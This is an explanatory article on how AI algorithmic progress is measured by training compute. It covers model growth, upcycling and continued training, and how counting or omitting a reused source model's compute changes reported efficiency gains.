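# Counting compute savings from reused models in measures of AI algorithmic progress

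## Training compute, algorithmic progress and the problem of reused models

Algorithmic progress in artificial intelligence is improvement that comes from better methods of building AI systems rather than from more hardware or spending. Researchers usually measure it by fixing a level of performance and tracking how much computation developers need to train a system that reaches it. If that amount halves in a year, methods have become twice as efficient.

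The measure is straightforward when every developer trains from scratch, but many developers reuse models they already have. They can use an existing model as the starting point for the next one, or train the next one on its outputs, and the new training run may then need much less compute. It is not obvious whether that saving is algorithmic progress, and the answer affects how fast the field appears to be advancing.

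### What training compute counts

Most modern AI systems are neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights or parameters. Training sets those numbers. A training run from scratch begins with random weights and uses no earlier model's weights or outputs.

A language model is trained on text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position the network outputs a probability for every possible next token, and the loss measures how bad these predictions are. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the actual next token, averaged over the text. After each batch of text, the training program shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the loss. Pretraining is the long first phase of this process, on general text. In shorter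 later phases, developers train the model to follow instructions or to reason at length.

Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model. One FLOP is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. Training compute measures the amount of arithmetic, regardless of its speed or price, so the same run has the same training compute on slow chips as on fast ones.

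Nobody needs to count the operations one by one. A standard approximation is

C ≈ 6ND

where C is training compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, gave the reasoning. When the network processes one token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2N operations. Working out how each weight should change takes a second pass, backwards through the network, at about twice the cost, or 4N. That gives 6N per token, and a run over D tokens costs 6ND.

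For example, the larger version of the Swiss language model Apertus has 70 billion parameters, and its developers trained it from scratch on 15 trillion tokens. The formula therefore gives 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The developers' own estimate, in *Apertus* (2025), is 6.74 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 7% higher. That difference hardly matters for comparisons involving factors of two or more.

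The formula leaves out the operations that compare each token with the others in its context. Kaplan and colleagues dropped them because they are a small share of the total unless the context is very long relative to the width of the network. In the pretraining run that *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes, they came to about 2%. For mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only part of the network, N is the number of parameters active per token. Later training phases need some extra terms. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) uses 6N per token for pretraining and for training on worked examples, but for reinforcement learning, where the model practises on problems, it adds the compute used to generate the practice answers and to score them with a reference model.

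### The ImageNet measurement

The measure in its present form comes from *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), by Hernandez and Brown, two researchers at OpenAI. They held performance constant and counted the compute needed to reach it. They borrowed the idea from computer science, where a better sorting algorithm is one that sorts the same list in fewer steps. Machine learning researchers tended to report progress as new accuracy records, with little regard to the compute used. These records are hard to add up because they come in different units, and equal gains in the same unit can be unequal achievements. For example, going from 94.99% to 99.99% accuracy is a much bigger achievement than going from 89% to 94%. Measuring compute at a fixed level of performance avoids both problems.

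"Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks" took as its fixed level the performance of AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier that set off the modern wave of interest in neural networks. That level is 79.1% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, meaning that the right label is among the network's five best guesses for 79.1% of the images. The study trained later network designs, mostly from open-source re-implementations, and counted the compute each one used until it matched AlexNet. The compute is the number of operations per image, times the 1.28 million images in the training set, times the number of passes through that set.

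The designs that held the efficiency record at some point, with dates from OpenAI's own summary of the work, were these:

| Network | Date | Passes through the data | Billion operations per image | Compute saving over AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | June 2012 | 90 | 0.77 | 1× |
| GoogLeNet | September 2014 | 8 | 2.00 | 4.3× |
| MobileNet | April 2017 | 11 | 0.57 | 11× |
| ShuffleNet | July 2017 | 24 | 0.14 | 21× |
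| ShuffleNet v2 | June 2018 | 20 | 0.14 | 25× |
| EfficientNet-b0 | May 2019 | 4 | 0.39 | 44× |

The last column is calculated from the two before it. AlexNet needed 90 × 0.77 = 69.3 units of work and EfficientNet needed 4 × 0.39 = 1.56, a ratio of 44. The models saved work in different ways. GoogLeNet does more work on each image than AlexNet, but needs so few passes that its total is still much lower.

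The compute needed to train a network from scratch to AlexNet's level fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. Hernandez and Brown compare this with an 11-fold gain over the same period from Moore's law, the historical trend in chip efficiency.

Hernandez and Brown report two effects that make this number less certain. AlexNet reached 78.8% accuracy, nearly its final score, after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data. If training had stopped there, the same method would have given a 30-fold gain. A small change to the training schedule of the newer networks also often raised their measured efficiency by a factor of two to four. Neither effect changes the conclusion that the requirement fell a great deal, but both show how much the measured gain depends on where the counting starts and stops.

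Gains over different periods are easier to compare as yearly factors or as halving times. If the compute requirement falls by a factor of g each year, then

halving time in months = 12 × ln 2 / ln g.

If the compute needed to reach a given level of performance falls threefold each year, it halves about every 7.6 months (12 × ln 2 / ln 3). If it falls tenfold, it halves every 3.6 months. The ImageNet result is a fall of about 1.7 times a year. The two end points alone give a halving time of 15 months, while Hernandez and Brown put it at 16. Estimates for language models show faster progress. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, lists estimates for pretraining with central values from about 3 to 20 times a year.

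### Compute as a common currency

A 44-fold saving on one image benchmark is weak evidence about other tasks or other kinds of improvement. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) used a single unit, the compute-equivalent gain, to compare techniques as different as giving a model a web browser and prompting it to reason step by step.

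Calculating the compute-equivalent gain starts with two models trained with the same compute, C, one in the ordinary way and one with the new technique. If the ordinary method would need an estimated compute C′ to match the new technique's higher performance, the gain is C′/C. In the paper's toy example, the improved model performs as well as an ordinary model trained with five times the compute, so the gain is 5. Like the ImageNet measure, which it generalizes, the gain is the compute the old method needs for a given performance divided by the compute the new method needs for it.

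Using a single number assumes that the gain is the same at every scale. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) replaced it with a function. If the old method uses compute C, the new one reaches the same performance with C/f(C), where f(C) can vary with scale. They tested this by training two kinds of language model, the older LSTM and the Transformer, which is the basis of current systems. The Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at a modest performance target and 29 times as efficient at a more demanding one.

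If gains grow with scale, the rate of progress also depends on which old method serves as the reference. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts Transformers. Their efficiency grows by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but the same models are always twice as efficient as ordinary Transformers, which gives a growth rate of zero. A compute-equivalent gain is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the reference method and the scale.

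Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency gain. It is the amount of compute that a developer using the methods of some reference date would need to get the same result. OpenAI compares this to adjusting dollars for inflation, since a given amount of compute achieved more in 2019 than in 2012. Hernandez and Brown roughly estimated that effective compute in the largest training runs grew 7.5 million-fold between 2012 and 2018, by multiplying a 300,000-fold increase in physical compute by a 25-fold gain in ImageNet efficiency. They describe this part of their work as more speculative than the rest, and it relies heavily on one image benchmark to represent all of AI. Forecasters still multiply a hardware and spending trend by an algorithmic trend, so any error in the algorithmic trend carries over to their estimate of effective compute.

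### What the final run leaves out

Each of these definitions requires a figure for the compute a method uses, and that figure depends on which operations are counted. Hernandez and Brown counted only the final training run of a finished design, which they list among the major limitations of their work. The total compute used in development can follow a different trend. Some improvements make networks less sensitive to their settings, so developers use less compute on failed attempts, and the count misses that saving. Other improvements take a lot of compute to find. EfficientNet came partly from architecture search, in which a program tries out many network designs, and its very small total excludes the compute used in that search.

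This omission seems tolerable for a design, because anyone who reads the description of EfficientNet can train it from random weights and get the 44-fold saving without repeating the search or needing access to anything its inventors own. But a later developer who wants to use trained weights has to get them from whoever holds them or train them again.

The ImageNet series avoids the problem of reused models because every network in it was trained from scratch. The same paper's figure for the video game Dota 2 is affected by the problem and is discussed separately below. Developers of large models often can't, or at least don't, train each one from scratch. Apertus is again a convenient example because its developers publish so much. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes a new version of the 70-billion-parameter model that continues training from the first version's weights.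 It trained on about 2 trillion more tokens, including images and audio, and after post-training it beats its predecessor on nearly every benchmark.

The additional pretraining used about 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP by the 6ND formula, or about 13% of the 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP used for the first version. Someone who counted only the new run would infer that algorithmic efficiency had improved by a factor of at least 7.5, since the new model is better than the first. Adding the two runs together instead gives a better model for 13% more compute. Xu and colleagues make neither claim, but both follow from their token counts.

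Other developers state total training compute. *KITE* (2026) presents a method for expanding a trained model into a larger one, and its compute figure covers training both before and after the expansion.

Apertus 1.5 differs from its predecessor in its data and post-training as well as its starting point, so a hypothetical example shows the problem more clearly. Suppose a developer trains a model with 10 billion parameters from scratch on 1 trillion tokens, using 6 × 10²² FLOP to reach a certain loss. A year later, a second developer trains a model of the same size to the same loss with 3 × 10²² FLOP. The compute-equivalent gain is 2, and the halving time is twelve months.

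But the second developer built the new model's starting weights from a smaller model that had been trained earlier using 4 × 10²² FLOP. Starting from random weights, the second developer would have needed 6 × 10²² FLOP, as the first did. The smaller model's training and the new run together used 7 × 10²² FLOP, which is more than the first developer used.

The second developer used less compute by carrying the old weights over into a larger network, and perhaps nobody knew how to do that a year before. But a third developer with the same knowledge and no trained model would still need as much compute as before to match the old performance. This leaves open whether the training method improved between the first run and the second, or only the second developer's stock of trained models.

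## How a larger model is grown from a smaller trained one

The second developer in the example above saved compute by building a network's starting weights from those of a smaller trained network. Researchers call this model growth, or warmstarting. The reused model is the source model, and the new model built from it is the target model. The target has more weights than the source, so the source can't supply all of them directly. Growth methods differ in how they set the extra weights.

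A network consists of layers of units. Each unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results and applies a simple function to the sum. A common choice is the rectified linear function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Adding units to existing layers makes a network wider, and adding layers makes it deeper.

### Widening a network without changing its output

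Chen, Goodfellow and Shlens (2015), in *Net2Net*, worked out how to enlarge image classifiers in both directions. They wanted to speed up experiments. Developers try long series of designs and usually train each one from scratch, even when it is only a somewhat larger version of the last. The solution in "Net2Net" is function preservation, which means choosing the larger network's starting weights so that it gives the same output as the smaller one for every input:

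f(x; θ) = g(x; θ′) for all x

where f is the small network with weights θ, and g is the large network with weights θ′. The large network then starts out exactly as good as the small one, and further training can improve it from there.

To widen a layer, the method copies some of its units and divides their outgoing weights. Take a network with two inputs, two hidden units and one output. Suppose that for some input the hidden units have the values 5 and 4, and that their outgoing weights are 1 and 3. The output is

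5 × 1 + 4 × 3 = 17.

Now add a third hidden unit by copying the second. The copy has the same incoming weights, so its value is also 4. Halving the outgoing weight of 3 gives each of the two units a weight of 1.5, and the output is

5 × 1 + 4 × 1.5 + 4 × 1.5 = 17.

The same holds for any other input, because the copy always has the same value as the original. The network now computes the same function with nine weights as it did with six.

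Two units with identical incoming and outgoing weights get identical updates in training, so an exact copy would stay identical to the original and add nothing. Chen and colleagues therefore add a little noise to the copy, unless the training method already has enough randomness to make the two units diverge. Some later methods split the outgoing weight unevenly instead. In the example, weights of 1 and 2 would still add up to 3, but the two units would get different updates.

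### Adding layers

To make a network deeper, "Net2Net" inserts a layer that at first passes its input through unchanged. The layer's weights form an identity matrix, so each new unit copies the value of one unit in the layer below. This works with the rectified linear activation function because the values from the layer below are already zero or positive, so applying the function again doesn't change them. It doesn't work with functions such as the logistic sigmoid, which would change the values again.

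Adding a layer that does nothing is easier in a Transformer, because each layer adds its result to its input instead of replacing it. If the last weights in a new layer are all zero, the layer adds zero and the input passes through unchanged. LLaMA Pro, an enlarged Llama language model, uses copied layers with zeroed output weights, according to *Optimal Transport Depth Up-Scaling* (2025).

Stacking is a cruder method that adds one or more copies of all the layers on top of the originals. Adding one copy turns a 12-layer model into a 24-layer model. The embedding layer, which turns tokens into numbers, and the output layer, which makes predictions, are not copied. Stacking does not preserve the model's function, because the first layer of the upper copy was trained on the embedding layer's output and now receives the output of what used to be the last layer.

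### Four operators and a puzzle

In *Stacking Your Transformers*, Du, Luo and colleagues (2024) sorted the existing methods into four growth operators and tried each one for growing a model in depth and in width.

| Operator | Width | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | Split units into copies and divide their outgoing weights unevenly | Stack copies of all the layers |
| Learned mapping | Multiply the old weight matrices by matrices learned for the purpose | Make each new layer a learned mixture of old layers |
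| Zero initialisation | Set the new units' outgoing weights to zero | Copy layers and set their output weights to zero |
| Random initialisation | Add random units behind a mask that hides them at first | Add random layers behind such a mask |

The source model had 400 million parameters and trained on 10 billion tokens. Each growth operator expanded it to 1.1 billion parameters, and each resulting model trained on another 97.5 billion tokens. A comparison model with 1.1 billion parameters trained from scratch on 100 billion tokens, which takes about the same compute as training the source model and one grown model combined.

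Stacking did best, with a final loss of 2.151, against 2.204 for training from scratch. Learned mapping and zero initialisation also beat training from scratch when they added depth, but no operator did when it added width. Random layers did worst, possibly because the method they come from adds new parts in many small steps and this test added them all at once.

This result is puzzling because most earlier growth methods relied on function preservation, and the winning method, stacking, breaks it. The loss jumps right after stacking and then falls quickly. To investigate, Du and colleagues deliberately broke function preservation in the width-copying operator by mixing 20% random noise into the weights. After 40 billion tokens, the noisy version's average benchmark accuracy was 0.41 points higher than the clean version's. Adding 20% noise also helped stacking slightly, but more noise clearly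 hurt it.

The noise test is less decisive than it looks, because even the "clean" version didn't exactly preserve the function. An appendix to the paper shows that width copying can't preserve it exactly in this kind of Transformer, because a step rescales the values inside each layer.

Better evidence comes from *When is Warmstarting Effective for Scaling Language Models?* (Mallik, Janowski and colleagues, 2026). Its method for widening a model does not preserve the model's function. It pads the source model's weight matrices with zeros up to the new size, shrinks the inherited weights to 40% of their value and adds random noise to all the weights. In tests on language models of up to 610 million parameters, this consistently beat the Net2Net method. Every variant tested got back to the source model's loss within a few steps, so the initial damage mattered less than how fast the model learned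 afterwards. Shrinking the old weights seems to help the new ones contribute to that learning.

Mallik and colleagues find that widening helps, most reliably when it doubles the model, while Du and colleagues find no benefit. Training length may explain part of the disagreement. The gains Mallik and colleagues report are largest below about 20 training tokens per parameter and shrink as training continues, and Du and colleagues trained their target models on nearly 90 tokens per parameter. Du and colleagues also count the source model's training compute toward the grown model's total, while Mallik and colleagues treat that compute as unknown and leave it out.

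Stacking isn't always the best way to add layers. In *Beyond Sunk Costs*, Wang, Ding and colleagues (2025) compared stacking, which turns layers 1, 2, 3 into 1, 2, 3, 1, 2, 3, with copying each layer in place, which gives 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3. They grew a mixture-of-experts model from 3 billion to 6 billion parameters at various points in its training. The two methods did about equally well when the source model had little training. Copying in place did better once the source had used more than roughly the compute-optimal amount of training, which a widely used rule puts at 20 tokens per parameter.

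Wang and colleagues trace this to a pattern that forms during training, in which the average size of the weights increases steadily from the lower layers to the upper ones. Stacking puts a bottom layer directly above a top layer, and the average weight size drops there by about ten times the usual difference between neighbouring layers. Copying in place keeps the increase smooth. In the 1.1-billion-parameter test by Du and colleagues, the source had trained on 25 tokens per parameter, close to the point where the choice between the two methods begins to matter. So it seems worth preserving some of the source's structure, even if not its exact output.

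### Why growth can save compute

Growth can save compute because the first part of training takes place in a smaller model. By the 6ND formula, a model a quarter of the size needs a quarter of the compute per token. In the test by Du and colleagues, the 10 billion tokens of source training therefore used as much compute as 2.5 billion tokens of target training. In general, if the target is g times as large as the source and the source trains on d tokens, source training uses as much compute as training the target on d/g tokens. Growth saves compute overall if the grown target needs over d/g fewer tokens than training from scratch would.

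The target model has a head start because it keeps what the source model learned in training. Du and colleagues tested whether the repeated layers could explain the head start instead. When they stacked an untrained source model, the result did about as well as ordinary training from scratch. The stacked model was clearly better once the source had been trained on only 1 billion tokens.

A small model can contribute only a limited amount. Du and colleagues found that, for a fixed total budget, there is a best time to grow the model. Growing it too early leaves the larger model little to inherit, while growing it too late uses too much of the budget on a model too small to make good use of it. They also found that the larger model should be two to four times the size of the smaller one, and that starting from a single-layer model was worse than training from scratch. Mallik and colleagues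 report a similar ceiling, beyond which the grown model learns no faster than one trained from scratch.

### Upcycling and continued training

Upcycling turns an ordinary dense model, in which every token passes through the whole network, into a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of a dense Transformer contains a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. A mixture-of-experts model replaces this block with several alternatives, called experts. A small component called the router selects a few experts for each token and combines their outputs in a weighted sum.

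The simplest form of upcycling copies the trained feed-forward block into every expert, adds a new router, and keeps the rest of the model. If the router's weights for the chosen experts add up to 1, the choice of experts doesn't affect the output at first, because the experts are identical. For instance, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 on two experts, the result is 0.7 + 0.3 = 1 times the old block's output. The model gains many parameters and starts with its old abilities.

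Identical experts have the same weakness as identical units in "Net2Net". According to *Marco-MoE* (2026), a report on a family of multilingual models made by upcycling, plain copying makes the experts less likely to specialise. Wang and colleagues note that upcycling often needs noise of 50% or more to make the experts differ, but 1% was enough when they doubled the number of experts in a model that already had a trained router.

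Many recent mixture-of-experts models use a larger number of smaller experts, each too small to hold a whole feed-forward block from the dense model, so developers cut the block into slices. The block's output is the sum of its slices' outputs, so the slices can reproduce it exactly. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), which describes Nvidia's training software, gives an example with four experts. The software cuts the block into two halves, copies each half once, and sets up the router so that it always picks one copy of each half. The new model's output is therefore the same as the dense model's when training starts. Each token takes about as much compute as before, although the feed-forward part has twice as many parameters.

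A developer can also reuse a model without changing its size by training it further, as with the new version of Apertus described above. There are no new parameters to initialize, so the model's function is preserved automatically. Each token takes as much compute as it would in training from scratch, so the whole saving comes from what the model has already learned. *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling* (2025) studies continued training and growth together as two forms of model reuse.

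### Growth planned in advance and later reuse

Some developers plan from the start to grow a model partway through its training. Others enlarge an existing model that was trained for another purpose. The change to the weights can be identical in both cases.

LongCat-Flash, a language model from the Chinese company Meituan, is a large example of planned growth. According to *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025), its developers first trained a 14-layer model from random weights on tens of billions of tokens, then stacked it to 28 layers and continued the same training schedule. The finished model has 560 billion parameters and trained on more than 20 trillion tokens. The small model therefore used at most 0.5% of the tokens. Because it had half the layers, it probably used less than 0.3% of the pretraining compute, so counting that compute or leaving it out makes almost no difference here.

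Other planned schedules have several stages. In *UpLoop* (2026), the model starts with a quarter of its final layers. The first step stacks two copies of them, which gives half the final depth. The second step keeps the bottom and top quarters of that model and uses three copies of the middle half. A 32-layer model therefore grows from 8 layers to 16, and then to 4 + 3 × 8 + 4 = 32. The models in *From Growing to Looping* (2026) gain four layers at a time in the middle, and a formula fixed in advance divides the 170,000 training steps among the stages.

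A developer who plans the growth can choose when to stop training the source model and has access to everything about it, including the optimiser state. This state is a set of running averages that the training program keeps for every weight and uses to decide how far to move it. "UpLoop" and "From Growing to Looping" both copy the optimiser state along with the weights. "Preservation Is Not Enough for Width Growth" (2026) adopts the principle, from earlier work on staged training, that growth should act on the full training state.

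In later reuse, the developer has to use the source model as it is. *Apriel-Nemotron-15B-Thinker* (2025) started from Mistral-Nemo, an openly released model with 12 billion parameters. It duplicated some of that model's middle layers and trained the larger model on 100 billion tokens. Continued training usually mixes in some of the original data so that the model doesn't forget what it knew. Mistral-Nemo's training data is not public, so the paper used an open collection of text instead.

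A case counts as planned growth if the source model would not have existed without the target, and as later reuse if it would have. LongCat is planned growth because its 14-layer model was trained only to be grown into the larger one. The full LongCat run starts from random weights, and anyone with the recipe and enough hardware could repeat it, as with EfficientNet. Apriel is later reuse because its source, Mistral-Nemo, would have existed anyway. A developer without access to Mistral-Nemo or a similar model would have to train one before following the Apriel recipe.

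Some cases fall between training a small model in order to grow it and reusing one that already exists. Wang and colleagues point out that developers routinely train small models to choose settings for a large run and then discard them. If a developer grows one of these into the large model, the source comes from the same project but would have been trained anyway. *Beyond Sunk Costs* simulates later reuse within a planned experiment. It trained a 17-billion-parameter source on about 600 billion tokens, well past the compute-optimal point, then grew it to 35 billion parameters and, after another 300 billion tokens, to 70 billion.

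### Use in recent large models

Large language models have rarely been grown from smaller ones. In 2024, Du and colleagues knew of only one that had used growth to speed up training, the Chinese model FLM-101B. In 2026, Mallik and colleagues still described growth as largely absent from production.

Several cases have now been published, however, including LongCat-Flash and Apriel. *Mi:dm 2.0 Korea-centric Bilingual Language Models* (2026) describes a model grown from one of about 8 billion parameters. Its developers measured how much each layer changed the values passing through it to choose which layers to duplicate, then continued training in two stages. *Reversible Foundations* (2026) describes a 120-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model built by growth. Upcycling is common enough that Nvidia supports it in its standard training software.

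*Reversible Foundations* also claims that growth is an "open secret" among leading developers, but its evidence is thin. For example, it cites OpenAI's prediction of GPT-4's performance from smaller training runs. OpenAI had to train smaller models to make that prediction, but it did not need to reuse their weights. LongCat-Flash shows that growth works in a very large training run, though there is no public information on how often the leading companies use it.

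## Which compute to charge to the new model

When a developer builds a model from an earlier one, everyone counts the compute used on the new model, but only some also count the compute that trained the earlier model. Leaving it out can make a method that uses slightly more compute in total appear to save a lot.

### Three ways to count

Four quantities are enough to set out the options:

- C₀ is the compute needed to reach the target model's performance from scratch.
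- Cₛ is the compute that trained the source model. If the source came from a still earlier model, Cₛ includes that model's training too, and so on back to random weights.
- Cₜ is the compute used on the target once the source existed, including any used to convert the weights.
- k is the number of target models that developers build from the same source.

The compute charged to the target is then one of these:

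marginal count = Cₜ

full count = Cₛ + Cₜ

shared count = Cₜ + Cₛ/k

These descriptive names are not established terms. Researchers usually report a percentage saving, and readers have to work out from the details which compute it covers.

The compute-equivalent gain is C₀ divided by the chosen count. In an invented example, training from scratch takes 1.00 unit of compute, training the source model took 0.50, and the target model needs a further 0.55 to reach the same performance.

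| Count | Compute charged to the target | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0.55 | 1.82× |
| Shared among 5 targets | 0.55 + 0.50/5 = 0.65 | 1.54× |
| Shared among 2 targets | 0.55 + 0.50/2 = 0.80 | 1.25× |
| Full | 0.50 + 0.55 = 1.05 | 0.95× |

Reuse nearly halves the compute on the marginal count but slightly increases it on the full count, so a developer with no existing models would use less compute by training from scratch.

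The marginal gain is always larger than the full gain, by a factor of 1 + Cₛ/Cₜ, which is 1.91 in the example. The factor is close to 1 for LongCat-Flash, whose source had very little training, and about 8.5 for Apertus 1.5, whose source was a finished model.

The choice of count also affects totals over several models. Suppose developers build five targets from the source in the example, using 0.50 + 5 × 0.55 = 3.25 units in all. Only the shared counts add up to this total, 5 × 0.65 = 3.25. The five marginal counts add up to 2.75 because they leave out the source. The five full counts add up to 5.25 because they include the source five times, which makes reuse appear to use more compute than training all five models from scratch.

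The shared count is unstable because k changes. The first target is charged 1.05 until somebody builds a second one, and then each is charged 0.80, although nothing about the first model or its training has changed. If the source is openly available, nobody may know how many models use it. Dividing the source's compute equally is also just a convention, since one developer may train the source further for an afternoon and another for three months.

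### Sources that were useful anyway

Many source models are products in their own right, though the example treats the source only as an input to the new model. If a developer wants both the small model and the large one, training each from scratch takes 0.50 + 1.00 = 1.50 units of compute. Growing the large one from the small one takes 1.05 units for the pair, a gain of 1.43×. If the developer wants only the large model, those same two runs still take 1.05 units, compared with 1.00 for training it from scratch. The technique therefore saves compute here only if someone has a use for the small model.

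The shared count can include the source's own use by treating it as one more share and dividing Cₛ by k + 1. A single target is then charged 0.55 + 0.25 = 0.80, and the gain is 1.25×. But half of Cₛ is presumably too small a share for a small source model with millions of users, and too large for one that was released but never downloaded.

Economists advise ignoring sunk costs, meaning money already spent, when deciding what to do next. The same reasoning supports the marginal count for a developer who already has a trained model and wants a better one, but not for a developer still planning both runs, who has yet to spend the source model's compute. *Sparse Upcycling* (Komatsuzaki, Lee-Thorp et al., 2022) describes a case in between. A developer who doesn't know whether a dense or a mixture-of-experts model would work better can train the dense one first and upcycle it once it stops improving.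 The dense model is then both a finished product and a source, although when its training began the developer hadn't decided whether to reuse it.

### What published savings include

Du, Luo and colleagues use the full count throughout *Stacking Your Transformers*, but several well-known papers on reuse leave the source out.

In *bert2BERT*, Chen, Yin and colleagues (2021) grew BERT-Base, a language model with 110 million parameters, from an existing model with 54 million. Training the grown model took 4.0 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, 45.2% less than the 7.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP for training from scratch, which is a marginal gain of about 1.8×. The saving fell to 23.9% when the source model had 35 million parameters. Growing a GPT model similar in size to BERT-Base saved 47%.

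Reuse accounts for only part of the 45.2% saving. For the first five passes through the data, Chen, Yin and colleagues also trained randomly chosen parts of the network instead of the whole. When they used the inherited weights but trained the whole network from the start, the saving was 38.4%.

The full count includes the compute used to train the 54-million-parameter source model, which was not reported. Reuse saved 3.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, so the two runs together used less compute than training from scratch only if the source model took less than that. If the source model, which is half the size of the new one, was trained on the same amount of text, it would have taken very roughly half of the 7.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP needed to train the new model from scratch, or about 3.7 × 10¹⁹. In that case, reuse saved little or no compute overall.

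The omission also affects comparisons between methods. In the same table of results, StackBERT, an older stacking method, saves 24.3% without starting from an existing model. It trains a 3-layer network for 5 passes through the data, stacks it and trains 6 layers for 7 passes, then stacks again and trains all 12 layers for 28. Its compute total appears to include the 3- and 6-layer stages. Because the 45.2% is a marginal saving and the 24.3% is a full one, the gap between them is little help in deciding which method a developer starting from nothing should choose.

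Wang, Panda and colleagues (2023) count the same compute in *Learning to Grow Pretrained Models for Efficient Transformer Training*. Their method, LiGO, is a form of learned mapping, and they include the compute for learning the mapping, which is negligible at the 100 training steps they use. With 10,000 steps, the saving on BERT-Base would drop from 44.7% to 38.9%. They leave out the compute for training the source model because the method is meant for models that already exist.

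The paper does give enough detail for a rough estimate of the full count. In a Transformer, compute per training step is approximately proportional to the number of layers times the square of their width. BERT-Small has 6 layers of width 512 and BERT-Base has 12 of width 768, so a step of BERT-Small takes about 2/9 as much compute. Its 220,000 training steps therefore use about as much compute as 49,000 steps of BERT-Base, or 12% of the 400,000 steps used to train BERT-Base from scratch. The table shows estimates made the same way for other models in the paper, including DeiT, a family of image classifiers.

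| Target and source | Published saving | Marginal gain | Estimated source cost, as a share of training from scratch | Estimated full gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base from BERT-Small (220,000 steps) | 44.7% | 1.81× | 12% | 1.48× |
| BERT-Base from BERT-Small (50,000 steps) | 35.2% | 1.54× | 3% | 1.48× |
| DeiT-B from DeiT-S | 55.4% | 2.24× | 25% | 1.44× |
| GPT2-Medium from GPT2-Base | 22.5% | 1.29× | 28% | 0.95× |

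The last two columns are estimates, not results from the paper. They assume that each source trained with the same batch size as its target and that GPT2-Base trained for as many steps as GPT2-Medium. They exclude the layers that handle the vocabulary.

On the marginal count, which treats source training as free, the BERT source trained for 220,000 steps is clearly better than the one trained for 50,000. On the full count, which includes source training, the two are equal, because the extra 170,000 steps saved about as much compute as they used. For GPT2-Medium, counting the source would turn the saving into a loss.

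Komatsuzaki and colleagues say more explicitly which compute they count. They call the dense model's training a "sunk" cost, and their graphs show only the extra training time after upcycling, relative to the dense model's training time. They do this even for the smallest language model in the study, whose dense version they trained themselves. For the larger ones, they downloaded Google's published T5 models.

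"Sparse Upcycling" found that upcycled models clearly beat the original dense ones after extra training that used about half the dense model's training compute. It also compared an upcycled language model with a mixture-of-experts model trained from scratch, which caught up once both had used about 120% of the dense model's training compute. At that point the marginal gain is 1×, because both models have had the same amount of new training. On the full count, which includes the original dense training, the upcycled model has used 100% + 120% = 220%, so its gain is 1.2/2.2, or about 0.55×.

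The same result limits the full gain earlier in training. An upcycled model with 50% extra training is presumably no better than one with 120% extra, so a model trained from scratch needs at most 120% to match it. The upcycled model has used 150% in total, so its full gain is at most 0.8×. For this model, upcycling makes sense only for someone who already has the dense version.

Counting the original model's training compute changes the measured gain even when both options start from that model. Komatsuzaki and colleagues report that raising an image model's accuracy by one percentage point took 58% extra training if they continued training the dense model and 13% if they upcycled it. The gain is 4.5× if only the extra training counts. Adding the original 100% to both figures gives 158/113, or 1.4×. Upcycling saves 45% of the original dense budget in both calculations, but that is a much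 smaller fraction of the larger total.

Reusing a model isn't always worthwhile, even when it has already been trained. *OLMoE* (2024), a report on an open mixture-of-experts language model, describes a test of upcycling a dense model that had already trained on 2 trillion tokens. The developers trained the upcycled model on 610 billion more tokens, compared it with training from scratch, and chose not to upcycle. One drawback they give is that the new model has to keep some of the dense model's design settings, including how its weights were initialised.

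### Adding up a staged run

When the whole process belongs to one project, the full count is easy to calculate. Each stage trains a model of fixed size, so the 6ND formula applies to each stage separately:

C ≈ 6(N₁D₁ + N₂D₂ + … + NₘDₘ)

where m is the number of stages.

Li, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *FLM-101B*, give the figures for a language model that grew twice during training, on a budget of $100,000.

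| Parameters | Tokens | 6ND |
|---|---|---|
| 16 billion | 245.37 billion | 2.36 × 10²² FLOP |
| 51 billion | 39.64 billion | 1.21 × 10²² FLOP |
| 101 billion | 26.54 billion | 1.61 × 10²² FLOP |
| **Total** | **311.55 billion** | **5.18 × 10²² FLOP** |

Li and colleagues' own total is 5.28 × 10²² FLOP, about 2% higher.

Using only the final size and the total number of tokens gives 6 × (101 × 10⁹) × (311.55 × 10⁹) = 1.89 × 10²³ FLOP. This is 3.6 times the true figure, mainly because nearly 80% of the tokens went through only the 16-billion-parameter model. Counting only the last stage gives 1.61 × 10²² FLOP, less than a third of the true figure. The same published model could therefore enter a dataset with compute figures that differ by a factor of almost 12, even if all the arithmetic is correct.

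The overstated figure is the compute it would take to train a 101-billion-parameter model on all 311.55 billion tokens. Li and colleagues report that their staged run took 21.54 days and estimate that training at full size throughout would have taken 76.74 days, a speedup of 3.56×. This speedup isn't a compute-equivalent gain, because it holds the number of tokens constant instead of the performance. A model trained at full size throughout might well have performed better. Li and colleagues considered a direct comparison impractical at that scale, and Du and colleagues later criticised the lack of one.

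Li and colleagues also split the compute by language. About 53.5% of the training text was English and the rest Chinese, so they list only the English share of the compute, 2.82 × 10²² FLOP, beside the model's English test scores. They do the same for a rival bilingual model, which keeps that comparison fair. But a comparison with a model trained only on English depends on the assumption that Chinese text contributes nothing to performance in English.

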